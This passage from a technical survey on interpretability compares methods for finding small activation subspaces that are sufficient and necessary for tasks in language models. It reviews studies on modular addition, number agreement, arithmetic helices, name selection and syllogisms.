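3. Compute HJᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the dot product of activation i with gradient j. It is large if the activation extends far in a direction to which the output is sensitive.
4. Take the singular value decomposition HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ and keep the r columns of U with the largest singular values, as Uᵣ.
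5. Compute HᵀUᵣ. A column of U has one entry per input, so it describes a pattern across inputs. Multiplying by Hᵀ adds up the activations with those entries as weights and gives a direction in activation space.
6. Turn these directions into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of Q. The core is the subspace they span, and QQᵀ projects onto it.
7. Keep only the core, then remove only the core, and measure the task performance each time.

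In the two-coordinate example, the output is y, so every gradient is (0, 1). The dot product of an activation with (0, 1) is its y-coordinate, which makes HJᵀ a 4 × 4 matrix whose rows are all 1, all −1, all 1 and all −1. It has a single nonzero singular value, 4, and the matching column of U is (1/2, −1/2, 1/2, −1/2). Mapping it back gives

- x: (10 − 10 − 10 + 10)/2 = 0
- y: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 2

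The direction is (0, 2), which normalizes to (0, 1), so ACE picks y. Keeping only y leaves the output unchanged, and removing y makes the output zero.

This worked because x and y are uncorrelated. For a linear output with gradient w, ACE returns the direction HᵀHw, which includes any coordinate correlated with the relevant one. Suppose x and y have the same sign in three quarters of cases. Their covariance is then 5, and ACE returns (5, 1), which lies mostly along x. If we keep only this direction, the output always has the same sign as x, so its sign is correct in only three quarters of cases. HJᵀ still has only one nonzero singular value, so we can't tell from the decomposition that the core is insufficient. The retention test in step 7 would detect the error.

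Schiffman gives two special cases of ACE. If the output is equally sensitive to all directions, ACE reduces to PCA. If the task has two classes and a linear output fitted to them by least squares, the rank-1 core is the difference between the classes' average activations, a direction that researchers already use to steer models.

PCA and ACE found the same subspace in a small transformer trained on a simple random process, but different subspaces in Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. Keeping only 32 dimensions at one site and 35 at another gave a score of 1.00 with either method. Removing the ACE directions lowered the score to 0.55, while removing the same number of principal components left it at 1.00. The principal components were therefore sufficient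 for the task but not necessary.

ACE takes little compute because it involves no training. In GPT-2 Small, gradients from 64 prompts were enough to determine the direction for verb agreement. When there are many inputs, two d × d matrices, HᵀH and JᵀJ, can replace the much larger HJᵀ. Researchers can set the size of the core by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values, by setting a threshold on the share they account for, or by using ablation results. In the last case, the ablations determine where to cut the list but don't change its order.

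One weakness is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas retention and ablation make large ones. The researcher must also know which output to measure, which is why Schiffman calls the method "hypothesis-driven". *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces* (2026) uses a related calculation for image models. It adds the covariance of the activations, a matrix built from "response" vectors, and a term for how the activations and response vectors vary together, then takes the leading directions of the sum. An adjustable weight sets the balance between these terms, and at one extreme the method becomes PCA.

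### Minimal viable subspace

MVS uses the retention test as its training objective. Kean and Boix-Adsera apply the projection at every token position of one layer and train the subspace so that the restricted model's predictions match the intact model's.

The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p is the intact model's probability for each possible next token and q is the restricted model's, then

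KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q)

The sum runs over all tokens and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. MVS minimises the average of this sum over the task's prompts, taken at the last token of each prompt, just before the model answers. The method doesn't require a list of correct answers, because the target is the intact model's output, including any mistakes.

The k directions must stay perpendicular and of length one, but an ordinary training step would break these constraints. The method therefore trains an unconstrained d × k matrix V and computes U from it at every step with a QR decomposition. In effect, the decomposition takes each column of V in turn, subtracts the part that lies along the earlier ones, and scales the rest to length one. Each run takes 1,600 steps with 16 prompts per step, and the model's weights stay fixed.

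A run covers one layer and one rank, so the search repeats over a range of ranks at each of 15 depths. The researchers score each subspace by how much of the model's advantage over guessing it preserves:

recovery = (accuracy with only the subspace − chance) / (normal accuracy − chance)

For example, if a model normally scores 99% on a yes-or-no task and 96% with only the subspace, the recovery is 46/49, or 94%. The MVS at a layer is the lowest-rank subspace that reaches a chosen recovery. For the ablation test, the researchers remove that same subspace without further training. If performance then drops, that is stronger evidence that the task depends on the subspace than if the subspace had been trained to break the task.

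The rank is an upper bound, since training can miss a smaller solution. At most layers, a search that started from random directions got stuck at a loss of about 0.69 (log 2), the loss from giving two answers equal probability when the intact model is certain of one. Starting within the 2,048 leading principal components helped, but at layer 6 of Qwen3-8B the search still stalled at 0.67 until Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed two coordinates inside the subspace, which lowered the loss to 0.0034. They attribute the problem to coordinates with very large values, like the one PCA would put first.

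### How the methods compare

| Method | Labels needed for the search | Hypothesis needed | Cost | What the objective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | None | None | One decomposition per layer | Variance, whatever its effect |
| DAS | The answer expected after each patch, which the causal model supplies | An algorithm with intermediate variables | A training run for each layer, token position and size (Boundless DAS learns the size) | A larger effect, towards the expected answer |
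| ACE | None | Which output measures the task | Gradients for a sample of prompts and one decomposition per layer | A larger effect, combined with variance |
| MVS | None | Which prompts represent the task | A training run for each layer and rank | A match with the intact model's predictions |

The last column affects how the results should be interpreted. Suppose the intact model gives an answer a probability of 90% in a two-way choice. A DAS patch that raises the expected answer to 99.9% has a loss of 0.001, while one that stops at 90% has a loss of 0.105, so training favours the stronger effect even if the model never produces it by itself. In MVS, the 99.9% prediction would have a KL divergence of 0.37 and the 90% prediction a divergence of zero. MVS therefore penalises exaggeration, but it also uses dimensions for anything that helps reproduce the output, such as the answer's format.

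*MIB* compares DAS with PCA on the same tasks. It helps PCA by using the causal model to select useful components, rather than taking those with the most variance. One test was to find the variable for the position of the right option in a multiple-choice question. Averaged over layers, DAS patches gave the predicted answer 76% of the time in Gemma-2 and 74% in Llama-3.1, against 64% and 72% for principal components. Selecting from the model's ordinary coordinates instead did about as well as PCA, with 63% and 69%. For the carried 1 in addition, DAS scored 54% in Llama-3.1, against 37% for principal components and 47% for ordinary coordinates. In Gemma-2, all three scored between 31% and 33%, perhaps because none of them found the carry or because Gemma-2 adds numbers in some other way.

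All four methods also assume that the relevant information lies in a flat subspace. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition based on *MIB*, methods that used nonlinear functions were substantially better at locating causal variables. If a variable lies along a curve, a linear search may overestimate its rank.

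## How few dimensions are enough for a simple task?

Researchers have found sufficient subspaces of one to about twenty dimensions for several simple tasks. The clearest results come from tiny networks trained on a single task. The solution to such a task is often known in advance, so researchers can check what a subspace contains as well as its size.

### A random process with four symbols

Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers with d = 64 to predict sequences made from the symbols A, B, C and D. Each symbol has a 75% chance of repeating and is otherwise followed by the next one in the cycle, with A following D. This is a Markov chain, meaning the next symbol depends only on the current one. The best possible predictor always guesses a repeat and is right 75% of the time, while a predictor that ignores the current symbol is right 25% of the time.

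ACE returned a three-dimensional core in each network. The intact networks were right 74.8% of the time. Keeping only the core left this figure unchanged, and removing the core reduced it to 24–26%. The core has three dimensions because the network has to distinguish four situations, and four centred points span at most three dimensions.

The three networks started from different random weights, and their final weights had almost nothing in common. Their cores were also nearly perpendicular, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees. The cores overlapped by about 3%, close to the average of 4.7% (3/64) for two random three-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space. Rotating a network doesn't change its behavior, so nothing makes different networks use the same directions.

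The contents of the cores matched much better. Schiffman compared them using canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of coordinates recorded on the same inputs and finds the pair of combinations, one from each set, that correlate best, then the next-best pair, and so on. For each pair of cores, the three correlations were 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93–0.96. In a larger control with 12 networks, random subspaces also had high values for the two largest correlations (0.89 and 0.65), but their smallest was only 0.16, compared with 0.95 for the cores.

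Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's coordinates at the next token from those at the current one, and calculated its eigenvalues. Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches and rotates space, and they stay the same when we change coordinates. The fitted matrices had eigenvalues of 0.75 ± 0.25i and about 0.5. The chain's table of probabilities has the same eigenvalues, plus an eigenvalue of 1, which every such table has. The complex pair describes a rotation of 18 degrees and a shrinking to 79% at each step, which means that the expected symbol moves around the cycle while the forecast fades towards even odds.

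The match is weaker evidence about the network's algorithm than it may seem. Even a core that merely gives each symbol its own point would yield these eigenvalues, provided the four points don't all lie in one plane, because the symbols themselves follow the chain. The networks' cores demonstrably distinguish the same situations and arrange them in the same way, up to a linear change of coordinates. They don't share directions, so nobody could copy a direction from one network to another without first aligning the two.

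### Clock arithmetic and redundant copies

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 30 + 40 = 17 modulo 53. Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers with d = 128 on half of the 2,809 possible sums. The networks first memorised these sums and got nearly all the others wrong. At about epoch 800 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), their accuracy on unseen sums jumped to 100%, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. The subspace that ACE returned was neither sufficient nor necessary until the jump, when it became both.

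Rotations can do this task. Choose a frequency k between 1 and 26 and represent each number a by the angle 2πka/53. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and full turns cancel. Each frequency needs one plane, so two dimensions would be enough in principle. To check whether the networks had learned this solution, Schiffman fitted a matrix that maps the core's average activation for each answer to the average for the next answer. After grokking, the matrix had eigenvalues of size 1, so it rotated activations without shrinking them. Each of the three networks used several frequencies, which differed from network to network.

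The cores then grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 as training continued to epoch 20,000, and by then the networks used nearly all 26 frequencies. The growth depended on weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, the cores stayed small.

It seems odd that shrinking the weights should make a representation larger, but weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which makes it cheaper to spread a job over many parts than to concentrate it in one. Suppose the right answer has to beat its rivals by a margin of 1, and a rotation of strength α adds α to the margin at a cost of α². A single rotation costs 1. Two rotations of strength 1/2 cost 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, and 26 rotations of strength 1/26 cost only 1/26. In Schiffman's version, the rotation with frequency k adds αₖψₖ to the margin,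 where ψₖ = 1 − cos(2πk/53), and training in effect solves

minimise Σ αₖ² subject to Σ αₖψₖ ≥ δ

where δ is the required margin. The solution is αₖ = δψₖ / Σψ², which is above zero for every frequency. The argument assumes that the rotations use nearly separate sets of weights.

*Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) proves a similar result for networks with one hidden layer: a network with the largest margin possible for the size of its weights uses every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus. Extra frequencies also make the right answer easier to pick out. With a single frequency, the scores of the 53 possible answers follow a cosine wave, and the best wrong answer scores 99.3% as much as the right one. Waves of different frequencies all peak together only at the right answer, so adding them widens this gap, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for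 Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes.

Redundancy explains why breaking a task can take more dimensions than performing it. At epoch 2,000, the first 10 ACE directions were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy, but Schiffman had to remove 18 to bring it near chance. With longer training, the number needed to preserve accuracy stayed stable, while the number that had to be removed kept rising. This is like the earlier example of an answer stored along both a and b, but with many more copies. The reported size of 50 dimensions is the largest of three counts: the dimensions needed to do the task, to break it, and to cover 99% of the strength of ACE's singular values. That size therefore reflects how long the network trained with weight decay more than how complicated modular addition is.

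By the same argument, networks should grok sooner when the modulus is larger, because they can spread the computation over more rotations. Schiffman confirmed this for moduli from 31 to 101. Networks with moduli of 11, 13 and 17 did not grok within 50,000 steps. A larger modulus also gives more training examples, but adding examples with the modulus fixed at 31 didn't produce the same speed-up.

### One axis for singular and plural

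In a sentence that begins "The key next to the cabinets", the verb should agree with "key" rather than with the nearer noun. Schiffman tested six language models on 1,200 prompts like this, using half to find the core and half to test it. Each prompt paired the subject with a distracting noun of the opposite number. Schiffman sought to explain the model's preference for "are" and "were" over "is" and "was", measured in logits, the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities.

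AUC measures performance as the probability that a randomly chosen plural prompt gets a higher plural preference than a randomly chosen singular one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the model always prefers the wrong verb. In every model, ACE found a single direction in a late layer.

| Model | d | Layer | Intact | Axis only | Axis removed | Axis reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
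| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 11 of 12 | 0.911 | 0.994 | 0.241 | 0.038 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 22 of 24 | 0.934 | 0.997 | 0.217 | 0.023 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 36 of 36 | 0.921 | 0.975 | 0.244 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 28 of 32 | 0.808 | 0.918 | 0.209 | 0.092 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 42 of 42 | 0.886 | 0.978 | 0.102 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 62 of 64 | 0.890 | 0.949 | 0.213 | 0.076 |

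Reversing the axis means flipping the sign of the activation's coordinate along it, measured from the average. After "The key next to the cabinets", this cut the probability of "is" from 51% to 1% and raised the probability of "are" from 6% to 75%.

Every model did better with only the axis kept than it did intact, and worse than guessing once the axis was removed. The distracting nouns probably explain both results. If something outside the axis pushes the verb to agree with the nearest noun, discarding it improves accuracy, while removing the axis leaves only that push toward the wrong verb. The rest of the activation therefore still affects the choice of verb, but in the wrong direction for these prompts.

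In GPT-2 Large, the core is one-dimensional partly because the measured output is a single number. The core comes from the very end of the network, where the preference is a linear function of the activation, so the gradient is the same for every prompt and ACE can return only one direction. But one layer earlier, where several directions are possible, the second had only about 1/2,500 of the first one's strength (its squared singular value). In the other five models, the ratio was between 1/531 and 1/40. One axis therefore dominates in the late layers, but this doesn't show how the earlier layers work out which noun is the subject.

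The axis also affects more than the four verbs that define it. When Schiffman reversed it while the models wrote text, GPT-2 Medium continued a line from the US Declaration of Independence with "all men is created equal", and Llama-3.1-8B wrote that artificial intelligence "have already made great strides". Prompts also fall in a similar order along the six axes, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.94 between model families. Some correlation is inevitable, since every axis separates singular from plural, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural.

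### Numbers on a helix

Language models also appear to use rotations for ordinary addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine functions: a itself, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The period-10 angle gives the last digit, the period-2 functions separate odd from even, and the linear term and the period-100 angle give the rough size. They call this structure a helix because it combines circles with a straight line. One of the nine functions, sin(2πa/2), is zero for every whole number, so the helix spans at most eight dimensions.

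To test the helix model, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum, replaced the activation on the first number's token with the fitted helix value for another number, and measured how much the logit of the corresponding answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.2 with the helix, 8.3 with a full activation from a real run, and 6.1 with the first nine principal components. Removing the helix impaired GPT-J about as much as removing the whole activation.

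Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the rest of the calculation in GPT-J. Attention heads copy the helices for both numbers to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that helix into an answer. They could not isolate how the MLP layers combine the two helices. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

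The helix also doesn't capture everything GPT-J's activations contain about a number, even though it works for addition. On three other tasks, patching nine principal components worked better than patching the helix: dividing by 5 and rounding down (a rise of 5.2 against 4.6 for the helix), multiplying by 1.5 (6.7 against 5.2), and solving x − a = 0 (4.8 against 4.6).

Periodic patterns are also easy to over-interpret. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and even in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same 10 billion tokens. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger pattern at period 10, but a linear classifier did no better than chance at predicting the last digit from them. With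 the transformer's embeddings, it scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the LSTM, numbers with the same last digit differed so much in other ways that the groups for different digits overlapped. The evidence for the helix is stronger because patching the helix changes the model's answer.

### Inferring what to add

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studies addition problems where, unlike in the sums above, the prompt gives only one of the two numbers and the model has to infer the other from examples. A prompt contains five examples, such as 5 → 8 and 21 → 24, and then a question, such as 40 →. Here the model has to infer that the rule is to add k = 3.

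Hu and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry k in Llama-3-8B-instruct, which has 1,024 heads:

1. For each k from 1 to 30, average each head's output over many prompts that share that k.
2. Add the averages from a chosen set of heads to the residual stream of a prompt that contains a question but no examples.
3. Check whether the model now adds k.

The model was right 87% of the time with five real examples and 85% of the time with the outputs of 33 heads. Most of these heads seem to supply only general information, such as that the answer should be a number. When Hu and colleagues kept the k-specific outputs of three heads and fixed the outputs of the other 30 at their average over all k, accuracy was still 79%.

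Each head's output has 128 dimensions, but six principal components explained 97% of the variance among the 30 averages. Keeping only those six in each of the three heads gave 76%. Four of the six dimensions vary periodically with k, with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so they determine its last digit. The other two have periods of 25 and 50 and indicate its rough size. These periods are similar to those in the helix.

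The three heads are less clearly necessary. Replacing their outputs with their averages over normal prompts reduced accuracy from 87% to 43%, so the model can get some information about k elsewhere. One of the directions distinguishes odd k from even k, but removing it from a head barely increased errors. A direction can therefore carry recognisable information that isn't needed for the task.

The result was also much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B. The best three heads reached only 29%, compared with 91% with real examples, and only one of the three had periodic outputs. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because Qwen splits numbers into single digits, while Llama treats each number below 100 as one token. Their analysis follows k from the examples to the end of the prompt, but does not cover the later step where the model adds k to the number in the question.

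### Days and months

Some quantities are circular. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) grouped similar feature directions in sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and found planes where the days of the week and the months lie around a circle in the right order. They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right.

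Engels and colleagues tested the circles by moving the activation on the day's token to another day's position on the circle and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and usually more than replacing the five leading principal components. A two-dimensional subspace is therefore enough to pass the day in the prompt to later layers. However, GPT-2 has the same circles and answered only 8 weekday and 10 month questions correctly, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it. Engels and colleagues found few other features that needed more than one dimension, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

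Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February, instead of rotating along the circle as in modular addition. Using DAS, they located the sum in a subspace at the last token after layer 18. Patching that subspace from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt made the model answer 14, and patching it from "6+8=" into a month question made it answer February. They could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the sum.

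The addition relies heavily on 28 neurons, or 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP block. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the block's other neurons reduced it only to 86%. The model also uses these 28 neurons for problems about weekdays, months and hours, and they fall into groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, not 7 or 12.

The steps of this task need different numbers of dimensions. The circle that holds the starting month needs only two. The best subspaces for the sum had 8 dimensions for weekdays and months and 16 for hours and ordinary addition. These were the largest sizes that Feucht and colleagues tried, so the sum may need more. How the model converts the sum into a month is still unexplained, and this step seems to cause many of its mistakes. Patching still recovered the correct sum for 63% of the month questions that the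 model got wrong.

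## Do reasoning and multi-step tasks also fit in few dimensions?

Most of the tasks in the last section depend on one or two values, such as a number or a month. Reasoning takes several steps that build on one another, so a small subspace at one layer might hold the result of only one step while the model computes the others elsewhere.

### Choosing between two names

The earlier example "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is an instance of a task called indirect object identification. The model has to detect which name appears twice and output the other one (here "Mary"). Earlier work traced how GPT-2 Small does this to 26 attention heads. Schiffman used ACE to look for cores for this task in the same six models as for verb agreement. Each prompt had a counterpart that repeated the other name ("Mary gave a drink to"), which changes the correct answer to "John". The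 scores are again AUCs, where 0.5 means guessing.

Schiffman first searched only at the last token and found a core of 7 to 21 dimensions in each of the six models. Keeping only the core left the AUC at 1.00 in every model, and reversing the core's coordinates lowered it to 0.015 or less. But removing the core left the AUC between 0.80 and 1.00, so these cores are sufficient but not necessary. Removal probably does less harm than reversal because it sets the coordinates to an average value that favours neither name, so even weak evidence outside the core can determine the answer. Reversal makes the core favour the wrong name, which can outweigh that evidence.

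Schiffman then searched jointly at the repeated name in an earlier layer and the last token in a later one. The table gives the total number of dimensions across both sites.

| Model | d | Enough to do the task | Enough to break it too | AUC after removal, search prompts | AUC after removal, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 6 | 16 (2.1% of d) | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 24 | 49 (4.8%) | 0.55 | 0.53 |
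| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 23 | 62 (4.8%) | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 24 | 67 (1.6%) | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 26 | 143 (4.0%) | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5,120 | 51 | 108 (2.1%) | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Breaking the task takes more dimensions than doing it, as with the redundant rotations in modular addition. Keeping only the larger cores gave an AUC above 0.99 on new sentences and names. The evidence that they are necessary is weaker. Schiffman enlarged each core until removing it brought the AUC down to 0.55 on the search prompts, so the fifth column mostly reflects that rule. On new prompts, Gemma-2 kept 38% of its advantage over guessing after removal. Each singular value is also typically only 1–8% larger than the next, so a stricter or looser cutoff would have given a different core size.

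The interventions also change the activations of only two tokens, at one layer each. All other tokens keep their full activations, including the first mention of each name, from which later layers can copy the answer. So the cores have to contain the choice between the names, but not everything the model needs to output that name.

### A linear map between the two sites

To find out how the sites are connected, Schiffman fitted a matrix A that predicts the core at the last token from the core at the repeated name:

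z_E ≈ z̄_E + A(z_S − z̄_S)

Here z_S and z_E are the core coordinates at the repeated name and the last token, and the bars mark their averages. Schiffman fitted the matrix using only ordinary runs. He then replaced the core at the repeated name with its value from the partner prompt and compared the resulting change at the last token with the matrix's prediction. The matrix explained 61–87% of the change.

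It also worked across models. Schiffman translated core coordinates from one model to another using linear maps fitted on half of 652 shared prompt pairs, and tested on the other half. Averaged over all 30 ordered pairs of models, a matrix borrowed from another model explained 60% of the change, compared with 77% for a model's own matrix and about 0% when the translation used shuffled prompts. Part of this success is easy to achieve because every swap reverses the same choice, so the last token's core tends to move in a similar direction. A model's own matrix removed 69% of the error left by the best single fixed direction, and a borrowed matrix removed 49%.

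Predicting the right answer took fewer dimensions than changing the model's choice. One direction at the repeated name is enough to predict the right answer, but moving the activation along it did not reliably change which answer the model chose. To reverse the answer in all six models, Schiffman had to combine a change for the difference between the names themselves with a change for the rest of the average difference between partner prompts.

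### Judging syllogisms

Kean and Boix-Adsera applied MVS to short logical arguments. Each prompt gives a rule, a fact and a conclusion, and the model answers 1 if the conclusion follows and 2 if it doesn't. For example, if cool desks are pink and this desk is pink, it doesn't follow that this desk is cool. For a rule of the form "if A, then B", there are four kinds of argument.

| Fact | Conclusion | Valid? |
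|---|---|---|
| A is true | B is true | Yes |
| A is false | B is false | No |
| B is true | A is true | No |
| B is false | A is false | Yes |

Validity depends on both whether the fact is about A or B and whether the fact is affirmed or denied. Knowing only one of these doesn't help determine validity, as in the earlier example of judging whether two facts agree.

Kean and Boix-Adsera also included rules of the form "if A, then not B", which makes eight kinds of argument. They combined these with 14 sentence templates, 48 sets of content, and two vocabularies, one English and one nonsense. The templates range from "all trains are clean" to statements that one set is a subset of another. Removing 32 faulty items left 10,720, half of them valid. They trained the subspaces on English items from 11 templates and tested them on three sets of 256 items: new content in those templates, the three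 unseen templates, and nonsense words.

A rank-2 subspace at layer 22 of 36 was enough for Qwen3-8B, and a rank-1 subspace at layer 21 of 48 was enough for Gemma-4-12B. Averaged over the two models, accuracy on the three test sets was 0.97–0.99 for the intact models, 0.96–0.99 with only the subspace kept, and 0.50–0.51 with it removed. Each subspace is therefore sufficient and necessary at its layer, and it doesn't depend on particular words or phrasings.

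Removing the subspace had almost no effect on recalling words from a list, answering factual questions, multiplying single digits, or naming the ink colour of a colour word. The models' predictions for ordinary text barely changed. Keeping only the subspace preserved performance on the syllogisms but reduced the other tasks to chance or below. This contrast is not very surprising, because removing one or two dimensions out of about 4,000 rarely harms performance, and there is no reason to expect two dimensions trained on syllogisms to support multiplication. The control tasks are useful mainly because they could have shown that the subspace was something all the tasks depend on, such as the part of the model that prepares its answer.

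The last layer tested did contain such a bottleneck. Kean and Boix-Adsera asked the same factual questions with the answers labelled either "1" and "2" or "A" and "B". The intact models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.6 percentage points between the two formats. Removing Qwen's syllogism subspace from the last layer reduced accuracy to 0% with "1" and "2" but did not reduce it with "A" and "B". Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 0% means the model had stopped giving the permitted labels. The late subspace therefore controls the output of "1" and "2", whatever the question. In Gemma, removal lowered accuracy in every format, though by different amounts. The subspaces at layers 22 and 21 passed this check, since removing them barely affected accuracy on factual questions with the same "1" and "2" labels.

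### The inference or only the verdict?

A subspace that isn't tied to the labels may still hold only the verdict "valid", after earlier layers have worked it out. Several results from Qwen suggest this. Linear classifiers could predict validity from the activations almost perfectly by layer 21, one layer before the rank-2 subspace. Inside that subspace, a straight line separates valid from invalid arguments. The sufficient rank is also higher in earlier layers. We would expect this if those layers still store the parts of the argument separately, because two independent facts generally need two dimensions and the verdict needs only one. However, the higher early ranks are only upper bounds, because the search often stalled in those layers.

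The evidence from Gemma is less clear. Classifiers became nearly perfect only at layer 24, three layers after the rank-1 subspace, and activations in a rank-2 subspace at layer 22 formed clusters that matched the kinds of argument. Gemma may therefore do some of the inference after the rank-1 subspace. A rank of 1 doesn't rule this out, because the method keeps one number for every token. The number for one token could encode whether the fact concerns A or B, the number for another could encode whether it is affirmed, and later layers could combine the two.

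Patching could distinguish these readings. The test would use two valid arguments, one with the fact "B is false" and the other with "A is true". If the subspace stores the two properties separately, patching only "concerns A" from the second argument into the first should change the first argument's fact to "A is false" and the model's answer to "invalid". If the subspace stores only the verdict, patching it from one valid argument into the other should change nothing. Kean and Boix-Adsera suggest comparing their subspaces with ones that DAS finds for known logical variables, which would amount to this test.

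They also tested a task with more steps, based on the PrOntoQA benchmark. The prompt lists rules about invented categories, such as "All cumps are plints", and asks whether a named individual belongs to one of them, which takes up to three steps. The intact models' accuracy was 0.736 for Qwen and 0.989 for Gemma. Accuracy fell both when they kept only the syllogism subspace and when they removed it. The subspace seems to contribute to longer deductions, perhaps by signalling that a conclusion follows, but these deductions also need information from outside it. Qwen's result is weak evidence, because its intact accuracy is only 0.236 above guessing.

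An earlier version of this task could be solved without reasoning. The category in every false question was absent from the rules, so answering "true" if the category appeared there and "false" otherwise got all 800 questions right. Qwen scored 0.998 on that version.

These results support only the narrow conclusion that, at one layer in the middle of each model, everything that decides the answer to a one-step syllogism can pass through one or two dimensions per token. The earlier layers that get the answer to that point use more dimensions.

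### Inferring a rule from examples

Two other studies use tasks where the model has to infer a rule from examples in the prompt. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3-8B on 34 relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. Normal prompts contained 12 examples of one relation, followed by a question. In corrupted prompts, the examples didn't follow a consistent rule, for instance because the answers were shuffled. Accuracy was 66.0% on normal prompts and 40.0% on corrupted ones.

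The team then patched activations at layer 30 (of 32) from the normal run into the corrupted run of the same question. It chose a subspace of 68–73 of the 4,096 dimensions by finding the directions in which activations varied most closely with the training targets. Patching 73 dimensions raised accuracy to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap (20.5 of 26 points). Patching the whole activation closed 98.1% of the gap, and patching the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of it.

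In a second test, the team patched in activations from a prompt about a different relation. The answer switched to that relation in 58.8% of cases with the learned subspace, 2.3% with a random subspace of the same size, 3.3% with a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no patch. The effect therefore comes from these particular directions, not the size of the edit.

It is less clear that the subspace contains the rule. Labels for 34 relations would give at most 34 directions, so the 73 directions must also reflect finer distinctions, presumably between answers. Two layers before the end, the activation from the normal run probably contains the answer, so patching it could transfer the answer without any rule. Patching from a question about France into one about Japan would help distinguish these possibilities, because a transferred rule should produce "Tokyo" and a transferred answer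 should produce "Paris". Tang and colleagues say that their results don't imply a low-dimensional mechanism for the whole task.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found a much larger subspace in Llama-3.1-70B. They gave the model example definitions paired with the matching words, then a new definition, such as "dried grape" for "raisin". They kept the directions in which the same concepts produced more closely matching patterns from layer 38 to layer 79 than shuffled data did. This gave about 1,180 of 8,192 dimensions, or 14%. The definitions come from a set of 1,854 objects, so the count should be much higher than for a yes-or-no question.

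Keeping only this subspace preserved near-normal performance at most of the layers tested. Removing it did more harm than removing a random subspace of the same size, and at the most sensitive layers it cut the probability of the right word to less than 37% of its normal value. But performance didn't collapse, so the subspace isn't strictly necessary. Xu and colleagues attribute this to partial redundancy. The subspace also isn't always small. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same procedure selected 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions.

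A choice between two values can need far fewer dimensions. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) used DAS to find subspaces of four or fewer dimensions that control which of two values from the prompt a model gives, such as an object's colour in a picture or its colour outside the picture. However, patching along random directions also produced the target answer 55–58% of the time, so only success above that rate is evidence for the learned subspace.

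### The same reasoning in prose, code and symbols

If a model has a general subspace for reasoning, it should use that subspace whether an argument is written in English or Python. Yuan and Su (2026) tested this in *Beyond Language* with 18 reasoning concepts, such as modular arithmetic and causal chains. They wrote three instances of each concept in six formats: English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and structured steps. At each layer of five models, they averaged the activations for each concept over all formats and kept the first ten principal components of the 18 averages.

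These ten dimensions do contain information that the formats share. Using them, a classifier trained on one format and tested on another identified the concept 53–72% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

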